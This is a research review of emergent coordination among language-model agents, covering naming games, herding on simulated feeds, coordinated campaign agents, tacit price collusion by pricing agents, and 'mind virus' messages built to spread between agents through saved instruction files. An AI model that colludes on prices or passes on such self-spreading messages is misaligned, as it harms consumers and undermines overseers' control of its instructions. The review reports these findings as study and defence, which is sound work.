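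He applied the test to a guessing game. Ten agents each name a number from 0 to 50, and the sum must equal a hidden target. They cannot talk, do not know the size of the group, and learn only whether the sum was too high or too low. If the target is 203, ten identical agents can never reach it, because their sum moves between 200 and 210. Some agents have to act differently from the rest, for example with seven naming 20 and three naming 21.

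Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents with each of three prompts. The plain prompt gave the rules and recommended guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. The second added a persona to each agent. The third added a persona and advised each agent to think about what others might guess and "adapt your own adjustment to complement the group".

After correction for bias, the typical S was above zero with all three prompts. But only about 3.5% of groups passed this test individually, fewer than the 5% expected by chance, so the finding depends on pooling the groups. On the measure of pairs, about 32% passed. When Riedl sorted guesses into three levels instead of two and used a stricter baseline, only groups with the third prompt showed synergy in pairs.

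Agents with personas differed from one another more consistently, and those with the third prompt did so most. The guesses of three agents together predicted the group's next error only with the third prompt. Yet success rates did not differ significantly between the prompts. Groups did better when synergy and redundancy were both high, but neither alone predicted success. Three of four other models solved 51% to 75% of the games, depending on the prompt, and the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, solved 5.5% to 14%.

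Riedl's test would not detect the "~fin" convention. If ten agents alternate between two tags in perfect unison, the group's current tag completely predicts its next one, which is worth one bit. Each agent's tag predicts it equally well, so subtracting one bit per agent gives S = 1 − 10 = −9. If all ten always use "~fin", nothing varies and S is zero. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, accept this consequence. They propose calling behaviour emergent only if it carries synergy, and note that cloned or synchronised parts can supply only redundancy. Flint Ashery and colleagues call a convention emergent if it arises from local interactions without a central institution, as a shared tag can.

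A positive S does not rule out planning either. The agents that showed the most coordination in Riedl's game had been told to complement one another.

### What changes when agents know their teammates

In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) compared three conditions: a common goal, knowledge of teammates and joint deliberation. On a simulated social network, ten agents campaigned for a political candidate and a hashtag among 40 agents with profiles based on real Twitter users. Half of the 40 leaned towards the campaign's views and half leaned against them.

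In one condition, the campaigners had only the goal. In another, they also had their teammates' names. In the third, they also reviewed their results every five rounds and each proposed three strategies. A separate agent then compiled a list of five from these proposals for everyone. Each condition had three runs of 50 rounds.

| Average result | Goal only | Teammates known | Joint deliberation |
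|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigners' re-shares that went to teammates | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Campaigners' comments that went to teammates | 48% | 63% | 65% |
| Similarity of campaigners' posts (1 = identical) | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Overlap in what campaigners re-shared | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Original posts with the hashtag | 42% | 47% | 54% |
| Re-shares by ordinary agents per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |

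Orlando and colleagues conclude that knowing one's teammates can produce nearly as much coordination as deliberation. Their conclusion holds for mutual support, which hardly changed when deliberation was added, but deliberation further increased overlap in re-shares and use of the hashtag.

Campaigners given only the goal already wrote closely matching posts, with a similarity of 0.89, compared with about 0.62 for the ordinary agents. A shared instruction would produce such a gap, but the ordinary agents' more varied profiles and opposing politics could also have contributed.

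The effect of knowing teammates is less clear than the conclusion suggests. The main text says that no condition included explicit guidelines for coordination, but the appendix describes the teammate prompt as adding "explicit instructions for coordination". The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the names from that of the instructions. It also used only one model, Llama 3.3 70B.

### Open discussion and tacit collusion

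A plan and a convention can overlap. Suppose an agent posts, "Shall we end with ~fin, so readers know the post is complete?" Twelve agents reply that they will, and 150 others later copy the tag without having seen the thread. The 150 have joined a convention that began as an agreement among the twelve. If the twelve later lose their record of the thread but keep using the tag because everyone else does, they too are following the convention rather than the agreement. Lewis's definition allows for this because it concerns why people conform now, not how the pattern began. Researchers should therefore report the origin of a pattern separately from what sustains it.

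Tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices above the competitive level without an agreement, is harder to classify. *Shall We Team Up* (2024) describes a game in which language-model agents set prices for competing firms. When the agents could exchange messages, they made explicit price agreements in the logs within 30 rounds. Without messages, prices still settled near 7 by round 400, above the competitive level of 6.

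Agents also do not need to be told to collude. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), pricing agents with broad, everyday instructions set prices consistent with collusion. Concern about price wars was part of the reason, since the agents set substantially higher prices when the experimenters implanted that concern. This fits the classic reward-and-punishment explanation, which *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) reviews. A firm that cuts its price gains customers at first, but its rival may later respond with a lower price, so both avoid cutting prices.

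A search would find no agreement between the firms, and the pattern should break down if they could not observe each other's prices or sales. By these tests, it resembles a convention. Unlike drivers who keep to one side of the road, though, each firm could profit in the short run by deviating. Agents on a forum could reach a similar arrangement by upvoting whoever upvotes them, each continuing because it could lose the other's votes if it stopped. These votes would mislead everyone else even though nobody had planned the arrangement.

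### Responsibility and remedies

Competition law treats planned and unplanned coordination differently. According to *Smart Agent-Based Modeling* (2023), explicit cartels are illegal in some countries, while tacit collusion often counts as legal.

On a forum, the cause of a harmful pattern also affects whom to hold responsible. If a common instruction produced the pattern, the obvious person to ask is the instruction's author. If the pattern is a habit from pretraining, it is for the model's developer to address. *When Agents Talk* (2026) makes a similar point about Moltbook, where people write the files that shape their agents, so an agent's harmful posts need not reflect any intent of its own. If the pattern is an unplanned convention, perhaps no one chose it, though the site's operator chose the ranking that spread it and the owners left their agents running.

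A remedy that works for one cause can fail for another. Suppose "~fin" triggers a fault in other agents' software. Banning the owner's 40 accounts on the first day might have prevented the spread, but after two weeks the other 160 agents are copying one another. The operator would then do better to strip the tag from posts before agents read them, and owners would have to delete it from their agents' notes. If the cause were a skill file, correcting one line might be enough.

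Tacit collusion involves no agreement to prohibit, but the conditions that sustain it can change. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that differences between agents generally weaken it, but differences in model size can strengthen it because the smaller model may follow the larger one's price. The agents also priced differently when plainly told not to collude. For this reason, *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* suggests that regulators may have to examine the agents' instructions and written reasoning as well as their prices.

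## Laboratory games in which agents settle on a shared name

In a laboratory game, the researcher sets what each agent sees, remembers and gains, rather than having to reconstruct it from a forum's records. The standard game for studying conventions is the naming game, in which randomly paired agents gain points for picking the same name. No agent sees the whole group, and agents gain no points for group-wide agreement.

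### How the agents play

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran the game with groups of 24 agents. All the agents in a group used the same model: Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 70B or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the main version, the agents chose among ten letters. Each agent gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch.

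Before each choice, the agent received a prompt with the rules, the permitted letters in random order, its score, and a record of both players' picks and the points from its last five interactions. The instructions were to maximise its own points, with no mention of a group. The prompt described a 100-round game between Player 1 and Player 2, although the partner changed from one interaction to the next. Any expectations an agent had were therefore about a single partner, which is well short of the common knowledge in Lewis's definition. The agent was also instructed to think step by step, but it had to give its answer first and the software cut replies off after six tokens (word fragments), so it could not write out any reasoning before choosing.

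With all four models, groups settled on a single letter. For every model except Llama 2, the oldest, this took at most 15 rounds of 24 interactions, or about 30 turns per agent. Llama 3 groups also agreed when they had 200 members, and when they could choose from the whole alphabet. The larger groups needed about as many turns per agent as the smaller ones.

Agents do not always agree on a name. Of the twelve small models that Bin Tareaf tested, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 1.5 7B never settled on one under the standard prompt. Llama 3.1 8B always settled on a name once its agents had a self-interested persona. Phi-3 usually settled on one, but never did when its persona was written as a table instead of a sentence.

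### Six interactions among four agents

Flint Ashery and colleagues also tested a version with only two names, Q and M, and measured how often a Llama 3.1 agent picks each name after a given history. The table applies their measurements to an invented game among four agents, A to D. The last two rows assume that agents repeat a name that has just worked.

| Interaction | Players | Picks | Likely next pick |
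|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | M and M | A: M (99%); B: M (99%) |
| 2 | C and D | Q and M | C: M (95%); D: Q (99.5%) |
| 3 | B and C | M and M | B: M (99.9%); C: M (nearly 100%) |
| 4 | A and D | M and Q | A: Q (84%); D: M (85%) |
| 5 | B and D | M and M | B: M; D: M |
| 6 | A and C | M and M | A: M; C: M |

Agents settle on a shared name mostly because each one repeats a name after a match and usually switches to its partner's name after a mismatch.

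A mismatch does not remove a name from the group. In interaction 4, D drops Q but A adopts it. Q disappears only because A picks M in interaction 6, which an agent with A's history does 16% of the time. If A had picked Q, the game would have continued. But every match on M creates agents that will repeat M, which makes the next agent more likely to meet one. Once an agent's memory holds little except M, a single encounter with Q rarely changes its choice.

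### Why one name keeps winning

In this game, M had an advantage that no test of a fresh agent would reveal. An agent that picked Q while its partner picked M, then picked M while its partner picked Q, picks M 55% of the time in the next round. When the letters in that history are swapped, the agent picks Q only 15% of the time. The two rates would be equal if the model treated the letters alike.

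Flint Ashery and colleagues use the term "collective bias" for a group's preference for one name when single agents, tested before any interaction, show no such preference. In 10,000 first choices, Llama 3.1 agents picked M 50.8% of the time, too close to half to count as a preference. By the third choice they picked it 56.3% of the time, and the group settled on M in all 40 runs.

Llama 3 agents also settled on M in all 40 runs, although they had picked it slightly less than half the time on their first turn. Llama 2 agents settled on M in 36 of 40 runs, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents did so in 26 of 40. When Llama 3 agents were tested with other pairs of names, they settled on X over Y and Alice over Bob in all 40 runs for each pair.

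The 40-to-0 results are very unlikely to be chance, but two closer results are weak evidence of a collective bias. F beat J by only 24 runs to 16. The paper counts this as a collective bias too, but a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 27% of the time. For Claude's 26-to-14 split, the figure is about 8%.

Sometimes a group settles on a name because its agents already favored it. When Llama 3 agents could choose any letter of the alphabet, they overwhelmingly picked A on their first turn, and the groups settled on A. Collective bias is harder to classify because the model's uneven reactions to particular histories are also present from the start, but those histories arise only through interaction. Testing the "~fin" agents with an empty feed could therefore miss a preference that appears once they have seen a few posts.

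### What group size changes

Running thousands of agents on a language model is expensive, so in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) recorded the model's probabilities for each memory an agent could have, then simulated large groups by looking up those probabilities. With two names, an interaction has four possible outcomes, so an agent that remembers up to five interactions can have only 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 different memories.

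The experiments used eleven pairs of words from a test of social stereotypes, and four models: Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4. Interaction could strengthen the preference of single agents, create one where they had none, or reverse it. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more came to favour "gay". The word a group settled on also depended on the model. QwQ and Phi-4 groups chose "her" over "his", while GPT-4o and Llama groups chose "his", though single agents of all four models leaned almost equally.

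As groups grew, the favourite won more often, until it won every time. With GPT-4o and the pair "White" and "African", the share of runs won by "African" rose from 63% in the smallest groups shown to 100% in the largest. The group size at which the favourite always won ranged from two agents to around 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

Averaging explains much of this. Suppose each agent has a 51% chance of choosing one word first and a 49% chance of choosing another. The less likely word still gets a majority of first choices nearly 40% of the time in a group of 24, but only about 2% of the time in a group of 10,000. Early luck can therefore decide a small group's convention, while in a large group the small biases in the model's reactions add up.

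A shared name is a convention only if the agents could have settled on a different one. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) concludes that the same shared word may qualify as a norm at one population size but not at another. It also notes that the original naming-game study was not designed to show where language models' norms come from.

A few groups never agreed on a name. Large Llama populations stayed divided between "old" and "young" and between "less" and "more", because neither word in either pair kept its majority once most agents were using it.

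De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, asked how large a group can get before agreement fails, using a different task. Each agent saw a list of all the others with the opinion each supported, labelled k or z, and chose an opinion to support. It had no memory and earned no points. If m is the lead of k over z as a fraction of the group, the chance that an agent chose k was close to

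P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

where β, the "majority force", measures how strongly the model follows the majority. Suppose 80% of the group supports k, so that m is 0.6. With β at 1, the next agent picks k 77% of the time. With β at 3, it does so 97% of the time.

No lasting majority forms below β = 1, and full agreement requires a higher β. When everyone supports k, each agent still picks something else with a probability of about e^(−2β), so in a group of N agents, about N·e^(−2β) do so at any time. That number falls below one only if β exceeds ½ ln N, which is about 1.7 for 30 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, β also fell as the list got longer.

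By this measure, De Marzo and colleagues estimated that the largest group that could agree was about 30 for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was well above the threshold even at 1,000, the largest size they tried. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes the limit to perception, since a model may judge proportions less well in a long list. That is plausible, but poor counting alone is unlikely to explain the limit, because De Marzo and colleagues found no major difference between models or list lengths in simple counting tasks.

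The same model's limit can also differ between tasks. Llama 3 70B failed beyond about 30 agents in this task, but groups of 200 agreed in the naming game. In that game, each agent saw five past interactions instead of a list of 199 opinions, and it earned points for matching.

### Overturning a name with a committed minority

Flint Ashery and colleagues tested how many dissenters it takes to change a name once a group has settled on it. They filled every agent's memory with successful matches on one name, then made some agents always use the other. They counted the convention as overturned when 95% of recent interactions were matches on the new name. The two names were M, which groups tended to favour, and Q.

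| Model | Group size | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The zero means that Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q for M without any dissenters. At the other extreme, the dissenters who overturned M in Llama 2 groups were a majority, making up two thirds of the group.

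In the human version of this experiment, which Centola and colleagues published in 2018, the threshold was about 25%. Bin Tareaf gives the range in which the change happened as 21% to 25%. Claude's threshold of 21% is close to the human result. An ordinary agent in the Claude group met a committed one about once in five interactions, so roughly one dissenting pick in a five-item memory was enough to start the change. But the other models' thresholds are so far from 25%, in both directions, that Claude's similarity to people may be a coincidence.

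The figures in the table are also rough. The Llama 3 figures come from three runs per condition, with a memory of three interactions instead of five. The other models had ten runs, and their groups had only 30 rounds to change. A smaller minority might succeed with more rounds.

There seems to be no general tipping point at which a minority of language-model agents overturns a convention. Bin Tareaf tried minorities of 10% to 40% on nine models that had formed conventions. The smallest minority that overturned the name in at least half the runs was 20% for two models, 30% for two and 40% for three. Even 40% was not enough for the other two, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B.

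### Could the agents be repeating what they have read?

One of Barrie and Törnberg's two objections to the original study concerns its software. In the classical naming game, which needs no language model, each agent keeps an inventory of names. One agent speaks a name, and if the listener already has it, both discard all other names. If not, the listener adds it. Barrie and Törnberg found a similar discarding rule in the study's code. They argued that the rule itself makes later matches on the same name more likely, so it is trivial when the model picks that name again.

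Flint Ashery and colleagues replied that the rule is a standard part of the game. They also argued that it explains only why two agents repeat a name after matching on it. When many pairs have matched on different names, this repetition makes it harder for the group to agree. The reply answers the charge of triviality well, but it does not show that agreement would emerge without the rule.

Language models do not always follow the classical rule. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) describes a version in which a model plays the listener and answers yes or no to each proposed name. Unlike the classical listener, it can reject a name it already has, or accept an unfamiliar one and discard all the others.

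The other objection, data leakage, is more serious. The models have probably read about coordination games, so they may know that players are supposed to converge. Barrie and Törnberg showed the game's rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked what the game resembled, what to do after a success and how it would end. Most recognised a coordination game and said to repeat the successful choice, and many, though fewer, predicted convergence. GPT-4.1 answered that rational players would "lock in" to the first choice that worked. Barrie and Törnberg think disguising the names would not help, because a model can still recognise the structure. They would be more convinced by a game that no model could have seen.

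In their reply, Flint Ashery and colleagues asked models whether they were facing one player or a whole population. Every model tested always answered one player, so any model that predicted convergence meant that two players would agree. If agents had kept using the first name that brought them a match, as GPT-4.1 recommended, the group would have stayed divided, because different pairs had first matched on different names.

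The reply also argues that reading about such games would not teach a model to choose M over Q, and that agents following a memorised script should have stuck to the convention when a minority challenged it. The first argument is strong, but the second is weaker, because an agent that had merely learned from its training data to copy its partner after a mismatch would also give way to a persistent minority.

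The two sides are partly addressing different questions. Barrie and Törnberg establish that models recognise the game, and nothing in the reply shows that the agents inferred from points alone how to choose names. Bin Tareaf's agents kept matching even when mismatches were rewarded, which suggests that some did not. Flint Ashery and colleagues establish that knowing the rule is not enough to predict the outcome, because the name a group settles on depends on who meets whom and on how a given model reacts to particular histories. The habit of matching may therefore come from training, while the name that 24 agents end up sharing comes from their interaction.

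### Who meets whom, and how much they remember

In the original experiment, any agent could meet any other. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) instead gave each of 16 agents three fixed neighbours. They used eight such networks. The four they call decentralised had short paths between agents and few tight clusters. The other four, which they call centralised, had longer paths, and most had tight clusters joined by a few bridges.

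The agents ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, chose among ten letters, and remembered their last 2, 5 or 10 interactions. Each combination of network and memory length had 18 runs of 1,600 interactions each, for a total of 432 runs. A run counted as settled once the number of letters in use no longer rose noticeably above its final level.

| Memory | Decentralised: interactions to settle | Decentralised: final match rate | Centralised: interactions to settle | Centralised: final match rate |
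|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 419 | 99.6% | 926 | 94.2% |
| 5 | 482 | 91.5% | 284 | 90.6% |
| 10 | 615 | 85.2% | 190 | 89.1% |

A group can settle without all its agents agreeing on one name. With a memory of ten, the centralised networks settled about three times as fast as the decentralised ones, but each cluster settled on its own letter. Agents still matched most of the time because they mostly met others in their cluster. A long memory helped each cluster keep its letter. In the decentralised networks, it delayed agreement because agents still remembered encounters with names that were dying out. The groups that came closest to a single letter had short memories and few clusters.

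Agents on the bridges between clusters matched less often than others in the same network, since their neighbours used different letters. This held in all eight networks, and the gap was smallest when memory was shortest. An agent that posts in two submolts with different habits would face a similar problem on a forum.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert showed 240 of the recorded histories to Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini, but did not repeat the whole experiment with them. The two models made the same choice as Gemini in 95% and 94% of cases, which suggests that they have similar individual habits. Groups of those agents might still divide differently, since small differences in reactions can decide which name wins.

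Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated much larger networks of 1,000 to 100,000 agents, using the stored probabilities of Llama 3.1, GPT-4o, QwQ and Phi-4. In 42 of the 44 combinations of model and word pair, every run reached agreement on every network, though the sparsest networks took up to twelve times as long as a fully mixed group. Unlike in the 16-agent experiment, the agents had only two words to choose from and their networks were random, with links that rarely form tight clusters. Both differences make lasting division less likely.

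Restricting which agents could meet seldom changed which word won, but it did in some cases. When any GPT-4o agent could meet any other, "she" beat "he" in 95% of runs with 1,000 agents and in all runs with more. When each agent had four fixed neighbours, "he" won 71% of runs with 1,000 agents and every run with 100,000. Llama agents with fixed neighbours reached agreement on "young" or "old", which fully mixed groups never did. This agreement vanished when the simulation reshuffled the neighbours before every interaction, so it depended on agents meeting the same partners again.

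Passaro and colleagues also repeated the committed-minority test. On the network where links were most unevenly distributed, the median threshold was 35% when the committed agents had few links, 16% when they were placed at random, and 3% when they were the hubs, meaning the agents with the most links. A forum where everyone reads the same few accounts has hubs of this kind, so a few stubborn accounts at the top of the feed might change a habit even where many ordinary accounts could not.

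These 2026 replications used models from 2025 or earlier. Stronger models that reason before answering might recognise that they are in a group, or settle on an obvious name at once.

### Points for matching are not upvotes

The naming game rewards conformity directly. If a share x of an agent's potential partners picks M, then picking M earns on average

100x − 50(1 − x) = 150x − 50

points. M is profitable once more than a third of partners use it, and its value grows as it spreads. Upvotes need not work this way. They come from readers, who may never write in the format they approve of. An author can also earn them by doing something new.

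Even in the game, the points may not drive the agents' choices. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert compared the agents' picks with two rules. Under the partner rule, an agent picks the name its partners have used most often, and under the earnings rule, it picks the name that has earned it the highest average. Suppose an agent has picked M five times, while its partners picked M twice and Q three times. M has earned it an average of 10 points a turn, and Q, which it has never tried, counts as zero. The agent would therefore stay with M under the earnings rule but switch to Q under the partner rule. The partner rule fitted the agents' choices better at every memory length, although the two rules usually led to the same name after the early rounds. This fits what Kwon and colleagues found with coding problems, where seeing earlier attempts affected the models far more than the rewards attached to those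 attempts.

The feedback in these games is also much clearer than upvotes, which don't show an agent what kind of post would have earned more. An agent that picks Q when its partner picks M learns at once that M would have earned it 100 points.

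## Experiments on simulated feeds: popularity cues and the spread of ideas

An agent on a simulated feed sees many posts with their like counts, as it would on a forum, whereas an agent in a naming game sees one partner's choice at a time. On a real forum, a response to approval and a habit of acting on whatever comes first go together. Researchers can separate the two on a simulated feed because they control the like counts, the order of the posts and the agents' instructions.

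Most of these experiments record what agents like, share or pass on, but few record how votes change what agents write afterwards. They therefore mainly test the half of the feedback loop in which readers make posts popular.

### One planted upvote

The benchmark for human readers is *Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013), a randomised experiment on a social news site. A planted upvote made further positive ratings 32% more likely (for example, 66 upvotes per 1,000 readers instead of 50) and raised a comment's final rating by 25% on average. Planted downvotes had no comparable effect because other users corrected them.

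In his own summary, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (2013), Taylor describes the result as path dependence, meaning that a comment's rating depends partly on the votes it happened to get first. The comments that got a planted vote were chosen at random, so their quality cannot explain the difference in ratings.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with agents in *OASIS*, a simulator that can put up to a million agents on a copy of X or Reddit. They concluded that agents were more likely than people to follow earlier votes.

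In the Reddit version of OASIS, though, a vote can change more than the number beside a post. The simulator ranks posts by a "hot score",

h = log₁₀(max(|u − d|, 1)) + sign(u − d) · (t − t₀)/45,000

where u is the number of upvotes, d the number of downvotes, t the time of posting in seconds and t₀ a fixed date in 2005. Among posts with more upvotes than downvotes, ten times the net votes are worth as much as being 45,000 seconds (12.5 hours) newer. If upvotes and downvotes are equal, the sign is zero and so is the hot score. One net upvote then adds the whole time term, which is more than 12,000 for a post from 2024.

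In a feed with this ranking, a planted upvote can decide whether agents see a post, so any extra votes the post receives may come from its visibility rather than from agents reacting to the vote count.

### Crowded feeds and stated habits

In *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?*, Peng, Tian and colleagues (2026) built on OASIS to imitate the Chinese microblog Weibo. Their 558 agents had profiles and follower links taken from real users, and all ran on Qwen-8B, a small model. Each run began with 50 real posts about the AI company DeepSeek and covered a simulated day. An active agent could read a post without reacting, like it, repost it, or quote it with a comment.

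The researchers varied the number of posts agents saw at a time (about 7, 10, 18 or 33) and the prompt's description of how users usually react. One version described liking as typical (about 80% of reactions), another described reposting as typical (about 90%), and a third included no such information, which made twelve conditions in total. The agents' own actions produced the popularity counts.

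Reading made up between 73% and 98% of agents' actions in every condition. Longer feeds reduced reactions to any one post. For the least popular posts, and with no stated habit, the odds of a reaction were 35% lower with 10 posts in the feed than with 7, 53% lower with 18, and 73% lower with 33.

In the fitted model, popularity had by far the largest coefficient. With the shortest feed and no stated habit, a one-step increase on the logarithmic popularity scale multiplied the odds of a reaction by about 102, raising the chance of a reaction from about 6% to 86%.

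This number is not comparable with the 32% from the human experiment, because Peng and colleagues did not assign popularity at random. Posts that suit the agents better collect likes early and keep collecting them, even if no agent pays attention to the count. The association could therefore arise whether the agents respond strongly or weakly to popularity.

The stated habits give firmer evidence because the researchers controlled them. When the prompt stated no habit, reposts made up less than 2% of reactions. When it described reposting as typical, they rose to between 62% and 83%, depending on the length of the feed. When told that likes made up about 80% of reactions, the agents liked 93% to 97% of the time, so they did not simply reproduce the percentages in the prompt.

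In Bicchieri's terms, the prompt gave the agents an empirical expectation, a belief about what others do, and they largely conformed to it even though nothing in the prompt required them to. But the expectation came from the researchers. A forum operator could have the same effect by writing "most members repost" into a file that every agent fetches, and the resulting habit would be planned rather than emergent.

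### Why the top of the feed can look like popularity

An agent that ignores like counts can still favour popular posts if they appear first. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) measured how much position matters. They gave 13,835 GPT-4o mini agents a fresh feed of 40 real tweets in each of 20 rounds. The newest tweets came first, but the researchers had assigned the timestamps at random, so a tweet's position was unrelated to its quality or likes.

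In the unmodified feed, 70% of the agents' actions went to the first three positions. The agents engaged with 85% of the posts at the very top but only 0.7% of those in eleventh place or lower.

The study's aim was to find ways to get users to engage with reliable news. In its main comparison, the other changes mattered little compared with position.

| Change to the feed | Estimated actions on news per agent per round |
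|---|---|
| None | 0.03 |
| Two news posts added in random places | 0.23 |
| Two news posts added in random places, under celebrities' names | 0.35 |
| Four news posts added in random places | 0.36 |
| Two news posts added in first and third place | 1.62 |

Doubling the number of added posts raised engagement by 60%. Moving two posts to the top raised it sevenfold.

If a feed sorts posts by score and agents upvote the first three regardless of their counts, all new votes go to the three posts that already have the most. The voting records alone would correctly show that popular posts attract more votes, but the agents would have voted the same way with the counts hidden. To separate the effect of position from the effect of visible counts, an experiment has to change one while holding the other fixed.

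*Agentic Microphysics* (2026) reports a test in which agents repeatedly visited a feed of 48 posts whose order changed on every visit. The like counts were hidden, real or planted. Agents chose almost exclusively from the first few positions. There, a visible like made them more likely to endorse a post, but additional likes had no systematic effect. Agents almost never chose posts near the bottom, even those with high like counts.

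If forum agents behave this way, the urn model, in which a format's chance of getting the next vote grows with its votes so far, would describe how posts are ranked better than it describes how readers behave. Once every post on the front page has at least one like, the displayed numbers would stop mattering, and a lucky early lead could grow only by moving a post up the page. Hiding the scores would then do little to stop the feedback loop, and shuffling the posts would do much more. An attacker could also direct the agents' attention just by controlling the top positions.

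People also favour the top of a feed, but probably for a different reason. A person has to scroll and may stop, while a model receives the whole feed at once as a single text. Language models use information unevenly across a long text, and Li and colleagues could not tell whether their agents favoured the top of the feed or the beginning of the prompt, because the two coincided. A simple remedy might be for agent software to reorder the posts before passing them to the model, whatever order the forum uses.

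### When counts alone cause herding

The position results do not hold everywhere. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) repeated the music-market experiment of Salganik, Dodds and Watts with agents running on 13 models. They generated 48 new songs so that no model could have been trained on text about them. Each agent saw all 48 titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each one.

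For every model, the researchers created 17 separate worlds. In one, 1,440 agents chose without seeing any counts. In eight others, 720 agents each saw how many recommendations every song had collected in that world, with the titles shuffled for each agent. In the last eight, agents also saw the counts, but the titles were listed by popularity.

Without counts, most models picked about evenly from all parts of the list. Only Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o mini leaned modestly towards the top. When the songs were shown with counts but in random order, position could not favour the leading songs, yet the recommendations of all 13 models still shifted from those made without counts. Different songs also won in different worlds. For 12 models, the first 30 agents' choices in a world predicted a song's later success there better than its appeal in the world without counts did.

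In 12 of the 13 models, agents' choices departed further from independent choices when the list was sorted by popularity. This is surprising if models pay little attention to position. Sorting may make the most popular items easier to spot, and the prompt told the agents what the order meant.

Hashemi and colleagues compared the agents with the people in the original experiment. On average, the agents' recommendations differed from independent choices about nine times as much as people's choices did when the list was in random order, and four times as much when it was ordered by popularity. People also corrected themselves better. In 15 of the 16 human worlds, the second half of the downloads matched the independent ranking more closely than the first half did. The agents showed no such consistent trend, and their average change was close to zero when the list was ordered by popularity.

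The comparison is rough because the people listened to songs, chose how many to try and downloaded the ones they wanted. The agents read lyrics and had to pick four. When agents could pick up to twelve, herding decreased, but the main patterns remained.

Stronger models herded less. Models that reason before answering strayed less than half as far from independent choices as the others did, and GPT-5 came close to the human level when the list was sorted by popularity. Across the 13 models, the correlation between a general capability score and the distance from independent choices was −0.85 with sorted lists and −0.55 with randomly ordered ones. Newer models may herd even less. But low susceptibility to herding did not guarantee that a group recovered from a bad start.

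Position dominated on the feeds but hardly mattered among the songs, probably in part because of the model. Li and colleagues used only GPT-4o mini, which was one of the two models that preferred early titles. Length probably mattered too, since a list of 48 titles is much shorter than 40 full tweets, and the agents in the feed study also had up to five earlier feeds in memory. The instructions also differed. An agent that must choose four titles has a reason to look through the list, while one that may react to anything can stop after three posts. Running the strongest of the 13 models on a feed of full posts would help to separate these explanations.

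### Ideas that agents pass on

Ideas can also spread without votes. An early example is Project Sid, a large 2024 simulation in which agents lived in the video game Minecraft. Its researchers observed cultural and religious traditions spreading among the agents.

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that lead agents who adopt them to pass them on. They used a team of six agents working on shared software, and a chain in which pairs of agents met briefly and exchanged messages. After each meeting in the chain, the agents lost their contexts, so an idea survived only if an agent had saved it in a file. A language model then judged from those files whether the agent had adopted the idea and was likely to spread it.

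The chain measures p, the probability that one meeting passes the idea on. An idea tends to grow if each carrier meets more than 1/p others. If p is 25%, for example, each carrier would have to meet more than four others.

An agent's situation made a large difference:

- Agents with no task and an undefined personality were the most susceptible.
- Agents with coding tasks spread ideas less, mostly because carriers got on with their work and never brought the idea up.
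- Agents that had been told they were on a social network accepted fewer messages, and often treated them as attempts at manipulation.
- Agents with a short warning about self-spreading ideas in their instructions were immune, and some of them persuaded the carrier to delete the idea.

Susceptibility also varied between models, but more capable models were not always less susceptible. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected the ideas completely, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the lighter Claude Haiku 4.5. Harmful ideas generally spread less than harmless ones. Ideas lasted better when agents saved them in a file that their software reloads every session, which makes self-edited instructions a weak point.

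The researchers used an automated search to find messages that spread well, so these results show what messages designed to spread can do and are weaker evidence about ordinary forum talk. The same search, run on a small replica of Moltbook, found no message that kept spreading through posts alone. The agents were more suspicious there, and the other posts diluted the idea. In one respect, then, a public feed protects agents, because a message has to compete for attention there, whereas an agent in a private exchange has little else to respond to.

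### How an idea changes on the way

Papadopoulos and colleagues found that ideas became distorted as agents passed them along chains of up to ten meetings, much like messages in the children's game of telephone. Agents often paraphrased an idea, and each paraphrase could shift it towards something the next agent would accept more easily. They also blended the idea with the helpful personality in their default instructions.

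One message that began as an argument for American dominance ended as a remark about the hardware and operating system the agents ran on. Another began with demands for AI rights, but after several meetings only the custom of acknowledging the next agent remained.

In these cases, the idea kept spreading at about the same rate while its original content faded. A researcher who searched for the original claim would conclude that the meme had died out, but tracing each message back to the previous one would show that it was still spreading in another form.

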